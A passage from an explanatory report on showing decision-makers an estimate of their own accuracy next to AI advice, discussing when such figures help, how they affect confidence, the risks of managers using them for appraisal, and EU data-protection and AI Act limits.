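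Hellings and Haelermans suspect that their students had little faith in the dashboard, perhaps because of its businesslike tone or inaccurate predictions. They suggest dropping the predicted grade and showing only facts, such as how much of the online work a student has done. The equivalent in the income task would be to tell her that her rules got seven of ten similar people right, without turning this into a percentage chance that she is right about the salesman. This would make the comparison less precise, but she could check the count.

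### When a figure helps

Some people found the low estimate useful. After seeing a score lower than expected, one participant in 2023 wrote, "It helped me reflect on my decision." Ten people said they reconsidered their answers in this way, while five said they lost confidence.

A bad result can lower people's confidence in their ability even as their performance improves. In *Cognitive Sex/Gender Differences and the Beliefs in Own Spatial Abilities*, people who received truthful negative feedback on a spatial task got better at it but became less confident in their ability to do it. They also rated the feedback as more credible, so dismissing it does not explain their improvement. The paper suggests that the feedback caused moderate stress, which can sharpen performance, and that some participants may have been good at putting bad news in perspective. This is another reason to measure accuracy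 and self-confidence separately.

Weaker learners sometimes gain most from seeing an estimate of their own knowledge. In one experiment, software that teaches database queries showed some students its model of what they knew. Test scores did not differ significantly overall, but among the less able students, those who saw the model did better than those who did not.

A high figure can also help someone who is right keep their answer when a confident AI disagrees. In 2023, the display helped most clearly on the two profiles where the AI was confident and wrong. But on profiles where the participant's figure was higher than the AI's and the AI was wrong, people using Adaptive Recommendation did better than the display group (p < .05), presumably because they never saw the wrong answer. A high figure can also make someone more certain of a mistake.

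### Who may see the record

To show a person her likely correctness, an organisation has to store a model of how she decides, and her manager may want to see it. Schools have long given staff similar forecasts about students. *A Preliminary Study of Grade Forecasting by Students* cites work from 2001 that predicted first-year grades so that counsellors could find the students most at risk of failing, and notes that little research had given forecasts to the students themselves. A manager could similarly use low estimates to offer training, or to decide whom to promote or dismiss.

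The 2023 estimate is too crude for a manager to use in comparing workers. If estimates and accuracy both follow a bell curve, the loose correlation between them in the 2023 test means that the person with the higher average estimate would be the more accurate one in only about two pairs out of three. Some of the errors come from luck in a 20-question test, but a manager checking the estimate would have the same difficulty. The estimate also depends on the cases, so someone who handles the unusual ones would get figures closer to 50% and could look worse than a colleague with an easier workload.

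Using the estimate for appraisal would also make it less accurate. Someone whose bonus depends on her figure has a reason to replace her rules with whichever ones score best, even if she doesn't follow them. The display would then overstate her accuracy and lead her to trust herself when she shouldn't. Recording every time she overruled the AI when her figure was lower than the AI's would have the opposite effect. She would be pushed to defer even when she had noticed something decisive, because a mistake made in agreement with the AI is easier to defend.

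EU law sets some limits. Hellings and Haelermans say they cannot publish their students' data without breaking the General Data Protection Regulation, which also gives people a right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems as high-risk if they monitor and evaluate workers' performance or allocate tasks by individual behaviour or personal traits. Employers will have to inform workers before using one. Ranking staff by their estimated correctness seems to fall under the first description, and routing cases by it may fall under the second. It is less clear how the Act would treat an estimate that only the worker sees.

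A designer can make misuse harder by limiting what the employer receives. The 2023 method needs only a person's rules and an archive of solved cases, so the rules and figures could stay in an account that only she can open. Managers could see averages for a whole team, enough to decide whether it needs training. The organisation would also have to tell people about these limits before they make their first 20 decisions, since someone who expects her manager to read the results may not decide as she normally would.
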